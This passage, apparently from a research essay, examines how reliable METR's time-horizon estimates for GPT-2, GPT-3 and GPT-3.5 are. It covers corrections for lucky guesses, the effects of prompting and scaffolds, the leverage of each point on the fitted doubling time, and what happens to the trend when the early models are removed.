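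But this makes the horizon depend on the format of the test. If METR removed the four options from the password question and asked for a file name instead, GPT-2's horizon would get shorter even though the model hadn't changed. On a test made entirely of four-option questions, success would never drop below 25%, so every model, including the program that picks at random, would have an infinite 20% horizon.

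METR also gave people only one try at each multiple-choice question, to keep random guessing out of the human times. Removing luck from the models' results too seems fairer, especially since the longer tasks that determine later models' horizons can almost never be solved by a blind guess. The corrected figures therefore better describe what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, though the published ones are correct as success rates on this particular set of questions.

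The choice may matter little for METR's main purpose. Writing for METR in January 2026, Kwa conceded that SWAA is lower quality than some easy non-software benchmarks, such as GSM8K, but argued that the trend's slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. Both 1.6 and 2.4 seconds fall within that range.

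## Would better prompting or a different scaffold have lengthened the early horizons?

A different prompt or scaffold could have changed the early models' answers, whereas correcting for lucky guesses or for the old penalty changes how METR interprets them. On SWAA, METR's few-shot prompt may not have drawn out everything GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do. On HCAST and RE-Bench, a scaffold that suits chat models may have hidden an ability to do tasks that take about a minute.

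### What a better SWAA prompt could be worth

METR's precautions kept the SWAA scores from being too high, but a better prompt might still have raised them. Language models are very sensitive to a prompt's wording, as Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues noted in *Toolformer* (2023).

The previous section's simplified test of two-second and eight-second questions puts GPT-2 and GPT-3 close to their published horizons when β is 1, so it can also show roughly how a higher score would change those horizons.

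| Model | Horizon at the measured score | With 10 points more | With 20 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (40%) | 2.5 s | 4.0 s | 6.3 s |
| GPT-3 (65%) | 8.0 s | 13.5 s | 27 s |

Ten points is about seven more correct answers out of 66.

How many points could a better prompt add? Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, tested the original GPT-3 rather than a stand-in. The model had to turn a request in English, such as a question about which meetings Alice has on 2 January, into a database query. Each prompt contained up to 20 solved examples. In some runs GPT-3 wrote the query as code, and in others as a stilted English sentence that software then converted into code. The researchers also tried restricting the output so that GPT-3 could write only valid queries. These are the average scores over eight subject areas:

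| GPT-3 writes | Output unrestricted | Output restricted |
|---|---|---|
| code | 51% | 66% |
| stilted English | 63% | 77% |

The same model gained 26 points without further training, though part of the gain may have come from the restricted runs considering ten candidate answers instead of one. The choice of examples also mattered. The best score was 77% when the researchers could pick the most relevant examples for each request from a pool of 200 solved ones, but it fell to 69% when they had only 20 and used the same few for every request.

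Most of this would not apply to SWAA, whose answers are already as simple as a digit or a single word, but better-chosen examples might help. A gain of eight points, as in the database test, would make GPT-3's horizon about one and a half times as long. Correcting for lucky guesses would shorten it by about as much.

GPT-2 probably had less to gain from a better prompt. Shin and colleagues tried few-shot prompts on GPT-2 and found the results too poor to pursue. GPT-2's short context window also leaves little space for examples.

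### Failed commands on the longer tasks

Kwa and colleagues reproduce part of a run in which davinci-002, the stand-in for GPT-3, got the command format wrong right after a reminder. It replied with five lines, each containing the name of a real tool (bash, python or submit), a single ">" and a command. The reply looks like a transcript of a terminal session, which a text-completing model would naturally write.

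A more forgiving scaffold could easily have parsed those lines, but running them would have made little progress on the task. They create an empty file, load Python's time module, wait ten seconds, exit, and submit a command in place of an answer. The task required a Python script, and the reply doesn't contain even the start of one. So the wrong format didn't hide a solution in this run, but a single excerpt can't show that the same is true for all 97 HCAST tasks.

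METR also put much less work into the early models than into some later ones. Kwa and colleagues report spending two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while every other model got the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. They add that good elicitation can make a very large difference and describe their results as a reasonable lower bound.

o1 and its preview version also struggled with tools and with feedback from their environment, so METR gave them different scaffolds. The one for o1, called Triframe, has the model propose six commands at each step, rate each of them twice, and run the one with the best average. The GPT-3 stand-in had more basic trouble with tools, but METR kept it in modular-public. METR now treats models more evenly. According to its time-horizon page, it tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses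 a suitable scaffold, and fixes spurious failures before the real test.

Two of the seven RE-Bench tasks are to improve early models. One is to write prompts and a scaffold that make GPT-3.5 as good as possible at programming-contest problems in Rust. The other is to fine-tune a small GPT-2 (train it further on chosen examples) until it works as a chatbot. METR rates each as eight hours' work for an expert.

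### How far scaffolds move newer models

METR has measured the effect of scaffolds on much more capable models. It ran its original evaluations on Vivaria, a platform it built, and later moved to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The scaffolds and prompts differed somewhat between the two platforms. In January 2026, METR published horizons for five models that had attempted the original tasks on both.

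| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Vivaria ÷ Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 0.9 |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | 1.1 |

The confidence intervals overlap for every model, but they mainly reflect which tasks are in the suite, and Vivaria and Inspect used the same tasks. METR therefore compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect, while the other three differences could be due to chance. The two significant gaps largely disappeared on the enlarged suite, where GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, and o3's was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

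A month later, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reported a researcher's test of whether commercial coding scaffolds would do better than METR's own. The researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Anthropic's Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop much like modular-public, and ran GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe. The researcher then used the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how often a result holds up. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

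The researcher read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did unusually badly, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. The researcher also reran Opus 4.5 with four times as many tokens, in case Claude Code needed more, but the model's horizon barely changed.

So scaffolds seem to move the horizons of capable models by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and often by much less. It would be a mistake to apply that factor to GPT-3. Newer models already write valid commands almost every time. Suppose a task takes ten commands and one malformed command ruins it. A model that gets the format right 99% of the time will manage all ten in 90% of its attempts, so perfect formatting could raise its score by only about a tenth. A model that gets it right 30% of the time will manage all ten in about six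 attempts in a million. METR's scaffold is kinder than that, since it allows another try after a bad reply, but a base model can still lose its whole score to a problem that costs Opus 4.5 almost nothing. (A base model is one that has only learned to continue text, without further training to follow instructions.)

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses two scaffolds because GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B are unreliable at long sequences of tool use. Those models get a simplified scaffold in which they only have to describe the next experiment. In preliminary trials, o1 and o3 did equally well with either scaffold, so anyone who tested only those two models would have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

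### What old and small models gained from newer methods

The most direct way to prevent malformed commands is to restrict the model's output. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software can set the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and rescale the rest, so the model cannot produce an invalid command. In *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from the same year. On a benchmark of unfamiliar online tools, the unrestricted model made syntax errors in over 90% of cases and scored 0%, but it scored 52% when its output was restricted.

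A score of zero can therefore be due almost entirely to format. But Mistral-7B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such models already have a rough idea of which tool to use. Davinci-002 showed little sign of knowing this in the run described above. The benchmark's main measure is also more lenient than METR's, because it counts whether a model reaches an answer within a limited number of steps.

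Fine-tuning can teach a model the format instead. *BenchCLAMP* (2022), a test of turning sentences into formal structures, found that restricting the output was essential for GPT-3 and its code-writing relative Codex when the prompt contained only a few examples. For models fine-tuned on a small amount of data, the restriction improved results by 2.7% on average, and with plenty of data by less than 1%. But even fine-tuned models did badly without it on tasks whose output had to cover every word of the input.

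Schick and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach tool use to GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and to four sizes of GPT-2. GPT-J first inserted possible tool calls, such as a division for a calculator, into ordinary text. The researchers ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the models on the text with those calls included. On three sets of maths problems, GPT-J's scores rose from 5–10% to 29–44%. The original GPT-3, about 25 times as large but without a calculator, scored 10–20%.

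Among the GPT-2 models, only those with about 775 million parameters or more learned to benefit from most of the tools. The models could also make only one tool call per question and couldn't feed the result of one tool into another. METR's longer tasks consist largely of chained tool calls, so better arithmetic with a tool is weak evidence that GPT-2 or GPT-3 could have completed them.

Much smaller models can at least learn to produce the right format. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model that Meta had released in 2022. After training on 187,542 examples of tool use, it passed 77.55% of a benchmark's tests, compared with 26% for ChatGPT. This result needs a good deal of caution because the training examples came from the same benchmark, ChatGPT did the grading, and grading did not require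 running the tool calls. The comparison also lacks a score for the model before fine-tuning. The results for ToolLLaMA, another small tool-using model, are more useful. It passed 16% of the tests when it followed a single line of steps and 30% when it could go back and try other branches, so a change of scaffold alone can nearly double a weak model's score.

The closest thing to a direct test of better prompting or a different scaffold on the early models is a hobby project, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). It applied METR's method to hacking tasks and included the largest GPT-2 and davinci-002. On 362 short tasks, lasting from about a second to four minutes, both models got few-shot templates with examples of tool use. Most of these tasks required all or part of a terminal command, and another AI model judged whether the answer would do the same thing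 as the correct one. The models didn't have to work in an agent loop or use a special bracket format.

Peters found that horizons on these tasks doubled about every five months and reached six minutes in mid-2025. Extending that trend backwards gives about a tenth of a second at GPT-3's release date and less at GPT-2's. The two models' results may be some way off this trend, but horizons anywhere near a minute would hardly fit it. However, most of the human times are estimates, each model had only one attempt per task, and Peters entered zeros for both early models on the longer hacking challenges.

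These experiments make it unlikely that a better scaffold would have lengthened the horizons of GPT-2 or GPT-3 much. GPT-3.5 might have gained more, because its stand-in follows instructions. In the two-point fit from the previous section, raising its HCAST score from 1% to 5% would lengthen the horizon from 50 to 95 seconds. A few engineer-weeks of work like that done for o1 might well have raised the score that much, though nobody seems to have tried.

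### Which methods should count?

Whether such gains belong in METR's figures depends on what the early points are supposed to represent. The points could represent what people could do with a model when it came out, or the most anyone could get out of it with methods invented later.

For GPT-3, ability at release and ability with later techniques are quite different things. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) dates the discovery that prompts alone can make a model use tools to 2022 and 2023, so people with access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 didn't have these techniques. This is a good reason to prefer ability at release, because METR's chart plots horizons against release dates, and crediting GPT-3 with techniques from 2023 would date three years of other people's progress to 2020.

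Measuring a model by its best possible performance makes most sense when the purpose is to judge risk. Anyone can still download GPT-2 and apply the latest methods to it, so its abilities in February 2019 were not the limit of what people could do with it. Kwa and colleagues lean toward this approach when they suggest that others repeat their work with more effort to bring out the full capabilities of leading models.

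METR gave GPT-2 a few-shot prompt, a technique that became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020. It ran the stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in a scaffold based on ReAct, a method from 2022, but without adapting it to suit them. On the longer tasks, the stand-ins therefore had newer methods than the first users of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did, but still fell short of what those methods might have achieved.

Fine-tuning makes the choice harder because it changes the model. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on 200 solved examples and restricted its output, and it averaged 73% on the database queries. GPT-3 averaged 77% with prompting and the same restriction. If fine-tuning counts as elicitation, most of the gap between the two models disappears on this task. OpenAI made its instruction-following models by training base models further, so a rule that allowed enough fine-tuning would leave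 no clear line between GPT-3 with good elicitation and GPT-3.5.

For a trend over release dates, a sensible rule would be to allow any method that leaves the model unchanged and was available within about a year of its release. This is close to how METR treats new models, which it usually tests soon after they come out. Under this rule, GPT-3 could be tested with restricted output and carefully chosen examples, because Shin and colleagues published both methods eleven months after its release. GPT-2 could be tested with little beyond the prompt METR gave it.

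### An experiment with one-minute tasks

A fairly cheap experiment could settle most of this. It would need about 60 unrelated tasks that take a person around a minute, such as looking up a fact or correcting one line of a short program. These tasks would be longer than SWAA's and shorter than most of HCAST's. As on SWAA, the human times should exclude time spent reading general instructions.

Each model would attempt every task in three ways:

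- in modular-public, as METR ran it;
- as text completion, with a prompt that looks like a terminal log containing several solved tasks, where software runs whatever command the model writes next and pastes in the output;
- as text completion with the output restricted to valid commands.

The GPT-3 stand-in is no longer available, so the test would have to use open base models, such as the largest GPT-2 or Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT. OPT would probably understate what GPT-3 could do, since it got only 6% on one set of maths problems in the tests by Schick and colleagues, where GPT-3 got 14%. A modern chat model should attempt all three versions of the tasks too. If its scores also rose sharply in the text-completion versions, the new format would probably have made the tasks easier.

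METR's fitted curve for GPT-3, with a horizon of 8.9 seconds and a β of 1, predicts that the model would complete about 13% of one-minute tasks, or eight out of 60.

| Successes out of 60 | Horizon they imply (β = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | probably under 3 seconds |
| 8 | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 1 minute |

Twenty successes from a model of GPT-3's class would mean that its published horizon is more than three times too short. Eight successes would leave the horizon unchanged, even if the same model scored zero in modular-public. In that case, the scaffold would have hidden a real ability to do one-minute tasks, but the curve, which is based almost entirely on SWAA, already predicted that ability.

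## Do errors in the early points make the long-run trend look too fast?

Errors of the size discussed so far would change METR's doubling time by weeks, and some would lengthen it while others would shorten it. If the true horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both four times as long as METR measured, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 would be about 258 days instead of 207. If both were a quarter as long as measured, it would be about 173 days. These figures come from keeping every point in the fit and changing only the early values, not from dropping the early models.

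### The twelve models in the original fit

Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to 12 models, each with a longer horizon than any earlier model they had tested. The dates and horizons below come from METR's TH1 data, as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*. The last two columns are calculated from the dates.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon | Days from the average date | Share of squared spread |
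|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | 2.4 s | −1,614 | 45.0% |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 s | −1,145 | 22.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 Mar 2022 | 36.3 s | −489 | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | −125 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 112 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 min | 301 | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.7 min | 339 | 2.0% |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 22.0 min | 423 | 3.1% |
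| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 Oct 2024 | 29.6 min | 463 | 3.7% |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 41.1 min | 507 | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 56.1 min | 588 | 6.0% |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 1.6 h | 639 | 7.1% |

The average release date, t̄, is 17 July 2023. The squares of the models' distances from that date, in days, add up to 5,793,245, and the last column shows each model's share of that total. GPT-2 accounts for 45%, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 together account for 68%.

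The slope of a least-squares line is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is a model's release date and yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. For these 12 models the top of the fraction is 27,934 and the bottom is 5,793,245, so b is 0.004822 doublings per day. The doubling time, 1/b, is 207.4 days, which matches METR's published figure. Kwa and colleagues give slightly different horizons for some models in their paper, such as 110 minutes for o3 and 39 minutes for o1, but with those values the answer is still 207 days.

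### How far one point can tilt the line

Each horizon appears only once in the formula, in the top of the fraction. Moving point i up by δ while leaving the others alone therefore changes the slope by

Δb = (tᵢ − t̄)δ / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)².

With base-2 logarithms, δ is a number of doublings, so making a horizon four times as long means δ = 2. For GPT-2, this changes the slope by −1,614 × 2 / 5,793,245, or −0.000557. The slope falls from 0.004822 to 0.004265 doublings per day, and the doubling time rises to 234 days. The same change to GPT-4, which was released close to the average date, adds only two days to the doubling time.

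| Model changed | Horizon divided by 4 | Horizon multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 186 days | 234 days |
| GPT-3 | 192 days | 226 days |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 173 days | 258 days |
| GPT-3.5 | 200 days | 215 days |
| All three early models | 168 days | 270 days |
| GPT-4 | 206 days | 209 days |
| o3 | 217 days | 198 days |

Flattening the line by a given amount changes the doubling time more than steepening it by the same amount, because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope.

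Some of these cases are hard to believe. A fourfold increase for GPT-2 alone would give it a horizon of 9.6 seconds, longer than GPT-3's. If only GPT-2's horizon changed, it would have to be about 12 seconds to push the doubling time past 240 days, the upper end of METR's 95% confidence interval. Multiplying both models' horizons by 2.6, to about 6 seconds for GPT-2 and 23 for GPT-3, would also be enough. To double the doubling time, both horizons would have to be 33 times as long. That would give GPT-3 a horizon of five minutes, about the same as GPT-4's, which is implausible to anyone who has used both models.

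A point's leverage is its share of the squared spread plus 1/n, where n is the number of points. For GPT-2 this is 0.45 + 0.08, or 0.53. If GPT-2's point moves up by one doubling, the fitted line at February 2019 moves up by 0.53 of a doubling, so about half of any error in the point doesn't appear as a gap between the point and the line. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2's horizon is right. The line through the 12 points explains about 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. A refitted line would still explain 98% if GPT-2's horizon were a quarter as long, and 94% if it were four times as long.

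METR wanted the old models because they have high leverage. Kinniment, one of the paper's co-authors, described in a LessWrong comment an early version of the graph that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. Extrapolating it by 12 months gave a 95% confidence interval of 30 minutes to two years for the horizon. Random errors in horizons change the slope of the trend line less when the release dates are further apart, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 provide most of the spread in dates. But a systematic error in those two models' horizons alone would directly bias the slope.

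Newer models have not reduced this dependence much. The updated trend of January 2026 reuses the original values for the three early models, so any errors in them carry over. Five models released after o3 set new records on the original suite, from Grok 4 in July 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Adding them gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's figure for models through 2025. GPT-2 and GPT-3 still make up 66% of the squared spread, because the new points are all at the other end of the line. Quadrupling GPT-2's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 196 to 215 days.

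### Which way each error pushes

The trend looks too fast if the early horizons are too short, and too slow if they are too long. The previous sections described errors in both directions. The table shows how a rough correction for each error, applied separately, changes the 12-model fit.

| Error | Effect on the trend | Correction tried | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA prompt too weak | too steep | 10 points more for GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 223 days |
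| Lucky guesses counted as ability | too shallow | GPT-2 to 1.6 s, GPT-3 to 5.9 s | 196 days |
| Stand-in for GPT-3.5 too strong | too shallow | GPT-3.5 to 15 s | 203 days |
| Scaffold unsuited to GPT-3.5 | too steep | GPT-3.5's horizon × 1.9 | 211 days |
| Old penalty on steep curves | too steep | GPT-2 and GPT-3 × 1.2 | 213 days |
| Overhead in human times for longer tasks | too steep | 3 minutes off each horizon from GPT-4 on | 211 days |

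Raising GPT-2's and GPT-3's horizons by 20% is probably too large a correction, because removing the penalty lowered some recent models' horizons by 20% but changed earlier models' horizons by less. The penalty also made the trend steeper by raising some recent models' horizons, but cutting o3's horizon by 20% adds only a day or two to the doubling time.

Human times for the longer tasks include time spent on instructions and submission, which SWAA times leave out. The overhead correction subtracts three minutes from the longer tasks' times, a guess at the typical overhead. This shortens GPT-4's horizon by more than half but hardly affects o3's. The doubling time barely changes because GPT-4's horizon has almost no effect on the trend's slope.

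Prompting and guessing matter most because they affect GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two models with the most leverage on the trend. The two errors might well cancel, which would happen if a better prompt added around eight points to the models' SWAA scores. Correcting both errors gives a doubling time of 210 days if a better prompt would have added ten points to each model's score, 228 days if it would have added 20 points to each, and 202 days if only GPT-3 would have gained.

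We don't know whether the errors together make the trend look too fast or too slow, because no one has measured whether a better prompt would have added three points or fifteen. Making all six corrections gives a doubling time of 218 days, which is longer than METR's estimate. Leaving out the correction for prompting gives 203 days, which is shorter. There is a weak reason to expect a small prompting gain, because GPT-2 probably had less to gain from better prompts than GPT-3 and counts for about 1.4 times as much in the slope.

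Better elicitation might also have helped the later models. If it had made every horizon 1.5 times as long, the slope would be the same. Weak elicitation makes the trend too steep only to the extent that it shortened the early models' horizons by a larger factor than the later models'. The scaffold comparisons in the previous section suggest that capable models lose fairly little from weak elicitation, but even a small loss would offset part of the correction for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The later models have no similar error that would offset the guessing error.

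### Why shared errors matter less

The formula also shows that METR is right to trust the slope more than any single horizon if all 12 horizons are wrong by the same factor. In that case, every point moves by the same δ, and the total change in slope is proportional to Σ(tᵢ − t̄). The distances from the average date always add up to zero, so the slope doesn't change. Halving all 12 horizons leaves the doubling time at 207 days, whereas halving only the three early ones reduces it to 186.

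Kwa and colleagues argue that models share the errors in their horizon estimates. This is convincing for models measured on the same tasks, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much less so for GPT-2 and o3, because GPT-2's horizon depends on SWAA and o3's on the longer tasks. If the SWAA questions happen to be unusually difficult for language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3 get shorter horizons and o3 doesn't, which makes the long-run trend look too fast.

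An error that mostly affected weaker models probably distorted one of the paper's own trends. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs whose creators had estimated how long each fix would take. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. People METR hired to fix four bugs from the easiest category, rated at under 15 minutes, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two bugs rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, in line with the estimate. The creators had assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and that knowledge saves proportionally more time on a short fix.

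Weak models solve mainly easy bugs, so underestimating how long those bugs take to fix shortened weak models' horizons most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 did slightly better on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. The SWE-bench Verified trend also covered little more than a year, so its slope was far more sensitive to such errors than the slope of METR's six-year trend is.

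### What the confidence interval leaves out

METR's interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time comes from a three-level bootstrap. The software randomly draws task families, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It recalculates the horizons and the trend line from this sample, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

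The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include and on chance variation between attempts. It accounts only roughly for the possibility that the SWAA questions were an unlucky sample, because SWAA has just five task families to draw from. But it can only reuse answers the models gave. All of GPT-2's answers came from the same few-shot prompt, so if that prompt lowered its score by ten points, the score will be about ten points too low in a typical redraw too, and adding redraws won't correct that.

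Redrawing the data doesn't remove the error from guessing either. Redraws with more multiple-choice questions tend to have more lucky answers, but on average the redraws contain as many lucky answers as the original data. METR also sets the guessing floor to zero each time it fits the curve. The interval is therefore centred on a trend that includes both errors, and its width doesn't allow for either.

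The bootstrap also doesn't cover errors in the human times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. To see how this noise affects recent models' time horizons, METR added more of it to the data in simulations and extrapolated back to a noise-free result. It treated the SWAA times as exact because they have essentially no effect on those horizons.

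The GPT-2 and GPT-3 horizons depend more on the SWAA times than on anything else except the models' scores. If every SWAA time were too short by some factor, both horizons would be too short by nearly the same factor. If the METR employees who did the SWAA questions were 1.5 times as fast as the outside contractors would have been, correcting for the difference would raise the doubling time to 220 days. The 1.5 figure is only an illustration, because METR hasn't published timings of the two groups on the same short questions.

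In a separate analysis of their forecasts, Kwa and colleagues did resample the models and multiply the human times by random factors. Resampling shows what happens when GPT-2 is missing or counted twice, but GPT-2's horizon is still 2.4 seconds whenever it is included. Random factors that differ from task to task partly average out across 66 questions, but a consistent difference between employees and contractors wouldn't.

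### Could GPT-3's horizon be anywhere from 4 to 30 seconds?

When METR published its results in March 2025, a reader on the forum LessWrong suspected that an error in the data or an accident of the method had produced the straight trend line. Horizons had apparently grown at the same rate before GPT-3.5 as after it, even though AI companies had much less money in the earlier period and were not yet racing one another.

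Another commenter agreed that the results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were "somewhat dubious", especially the one for GPT-2, because they depended on how SWAA related to the longer tasks. But the commenter said GPT-3 wouldn't be wildly further off the trend at any horizon from 4 to 30 seconds, and that GPT-2's result was consistent with a horizon almost too short to measure.

Under the leverage formula, reducing GPT-3's horizon from 8.9 to 4 seconds gives δ = −1.15 and a doubling time of 198 days. Increasing it to 30 seconds gives δ = 1.75 and a doubling time of 223 days. Both doubling times are well inside METR's interval, so the commenter was right about GPT-3's effect on the slope.

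GPT-3 lies almost exactly on the current trend line, with a horizon of 8.9 seconds compared with a fitted 8.3. If its horizon were 4 seconds, it would lie below the refitted line by a factor of 1.6, which is unremarkable, since GPT-3.5 already lies below the existing line by a factor of two. At 30 seconds, the upper end of the range, GPT-3 would lie above the new line by a factor of 2.5 and GPT-3.5 would lie below it by the same factor. They would be the two worst-fitting points in the trend, and horizons would have grown by only a fifth in the 22 months between the two models. The chart would then have a visible kink, though it would still look like rapid exponential growth overall.

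The commenter's argument supports the trend more than the 8.9-second horizon. The trend line is compatible with any value in a more than sevenfold range, so it can't show that 8.9 seconds is correct. The range is this wide because horizons grew by a factor of 2,400 from GPT-2 to o3, or about 11 doublings, and an error of one or two doublings at the start is small by comparison.

GPT-2 has more leverage, so errors in its horizon change the slope more. If its horizon were wrong by the same factors as in the commenter's range for GPT-3, it would lie between about 1.1 and 8 seconds, and the doubling time would be between 194 and 231 days. Kwa's later argument that the slope is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds is also only roughly true. Those two values give doubling times of 183 and 211 days, a difference of about 15%.

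## What happens to the trend and its forecasts when the early models are removed?

Removing the early models makes the trend faster. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, the 12-model fit gives a doubling time of 173 days instead of 207. Correcting the same two models for weak prompting lengthens the doubling time, as the previous section found, because longer early horizons flatten the line. So dropping the early models because their horizons seem too short moves the doubling time in the wrong direction.

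### Dropping the oldest models one at a time

The table uses the same horizons and release dates as before and removes the oldest remaining model at each step. The 95% range comes only from how widely the models scatter around each line. It treats their deviations as independent, so it leaves out errors that several models share.

| Oldest model kept | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range |
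|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 207 days | 187–233 |
| GPT-3 | 11 | 196 days | 171–228 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 173 days | 146–213 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 188 days | 142–280 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 146 days | 111–214 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 114 days | 92–150 |

Removing GPT-3 alone changes the doubling time by only about a day, because its point lies almost on the fitted line. If GPT-2 has already been removed, removing GPT-3 as well shortens the doubling time by another 22 days, because GPT-3 is then the oldest point and lies well above the line fitted to the ten later models.

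Removing GPT-3.5 as well raises the doubling time from 173 to 188 days. The line through the nine later models passes through 57 seconds on GPT-3.5's release date, but METR measured 36 seconds, so removing this low point makes the line flatter. GPT-3.5 also has far more influence on the ten-model fit than on the full fit, because it accounts for 52% of the squared spread in release dates without GPT-2 and GPT-3, compared with 4% with them. If the stand-in was too strong and GPT-3.5's true horizon was 15 seconds, the ten-model doubling time would be 151 days instead of 173, while the 12-model doubling time would fall by only four days.

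With more data, removing GPT-3.5 no longer raises the doubling time much. Adding the five record-setting models from Grok 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, again on the original task suite, gives a doubling time of 196 days with every model included, 183 without GPT-2, 164 without GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 165 without all three early models. Removing GPT-3.5 barely changes the result because the line through the later models now passes through 39 seconds on its release date, close to its measured time horizon.

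### Why correcting and deleting pull in opposite directions

Removing GPT-2 has the same effect on the trend line as halving its time horizon, from the 2.4 seconds that METR measured to 1.2 seconds. The line fitted to the other 11 models passes through 1.2 seconds in February 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and adding a point that lies exactly on a least-squares line doesn't change the line.

The previous section's formula for moving one point gives the same answer. Going from 2.4 to 1.2 seconds is a change of about −1.02 doublings, so

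Δb = (−1,614 × −1.02) / 5,793,245 ≈ 0.000284.

The slope rises from 0.004822 to about 0.005106 doublings per day, which is a doubling time of 196 days.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-2 and GPT-3 together. Extended backwards, the line through the other ten models reaches 0.5 seconds on GPT-2's release date and 3.1 seconds on GPT-3's.

| Treatment of the two models | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Doubling time |
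|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as measured | 2.4 s | 8.9 s | 207 days |
| Kept, with horizons four times as long | 9.6 s | 35.6 s | 258 days |
| Removed | 0.5 s (implied) | 3.1 s (implied) | 173 days |

Both findings are therefore true. Early horizons that are too short make the full fit too steep, and the early horizons METR measured are still longer than expected from the later models alone. If METR had measured a horizon below 1.2 seconds for GPT-2, removing GPT-2 would have slowed the trend.

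The fit without the early models gives 196 days whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or ten seconds, which is an advantage if GPT-2's measurement is worthless. But if the measurement is only rough, removing it discards something we can be fairly sure of, which is that the best model of early 2019 could do tasks of a few seconds and not much more.

The 173-day trend probably did not run unchanged all the way back to 2019. Lucky guesses did lengthen the measured horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but correcting for them gives about 1.6 seconds for GPT-2 and 5.9 seconds for GPT-3, which closes less than half the gap to the values the trend implies, on a logarithmic scale. The implied value for GPT-2, half a second, is also about what a program that picked options at random would get under METR's formula, and GPT-2 scored 40% on SWAA, well above chance.

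### METR's own fits without the early models

In a similar check, Kwa and colleagues at METR started with GPT-4, but they also left out the SWAA questions and included some models that were only near the frontier. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, the doubling time for 2023 to 2025 was 172 days, compared with 207 for the whole period. They describe the 2023 to 2025 trend as possibly faster but say the difference is within the margin of error.

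The first version of the paper drew a more confident conclusion, that the 2023–2025 trend "retrodicts" the longer one well, meaning that it correctly predicts the past when extended backwards. That version estimated a doubling time of 191 days for the later models and 212 days for the whole period, and the two rates agreed to within 11%. In the current version, which adds OpenAI's o3 to this check, the shorter doubling time is 17% below the longer one.

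The nine-model line in the first table still predicts the early horizons fairly well when extended backward. It gives 0.9 seconds for GPT-2, 5.1 for GPT-3 and 57 for GPT-3.5, so the measured horizons are 2.6, 1.7 and 0.6 times the predicted ones. The largest error, for GPT-2, is a bit more than one doubling over a trend of 11 doublings. This gives some independent support to the early horizons, because the later models' horizons depend mostly on longer tasks that the early models nearly always failed.

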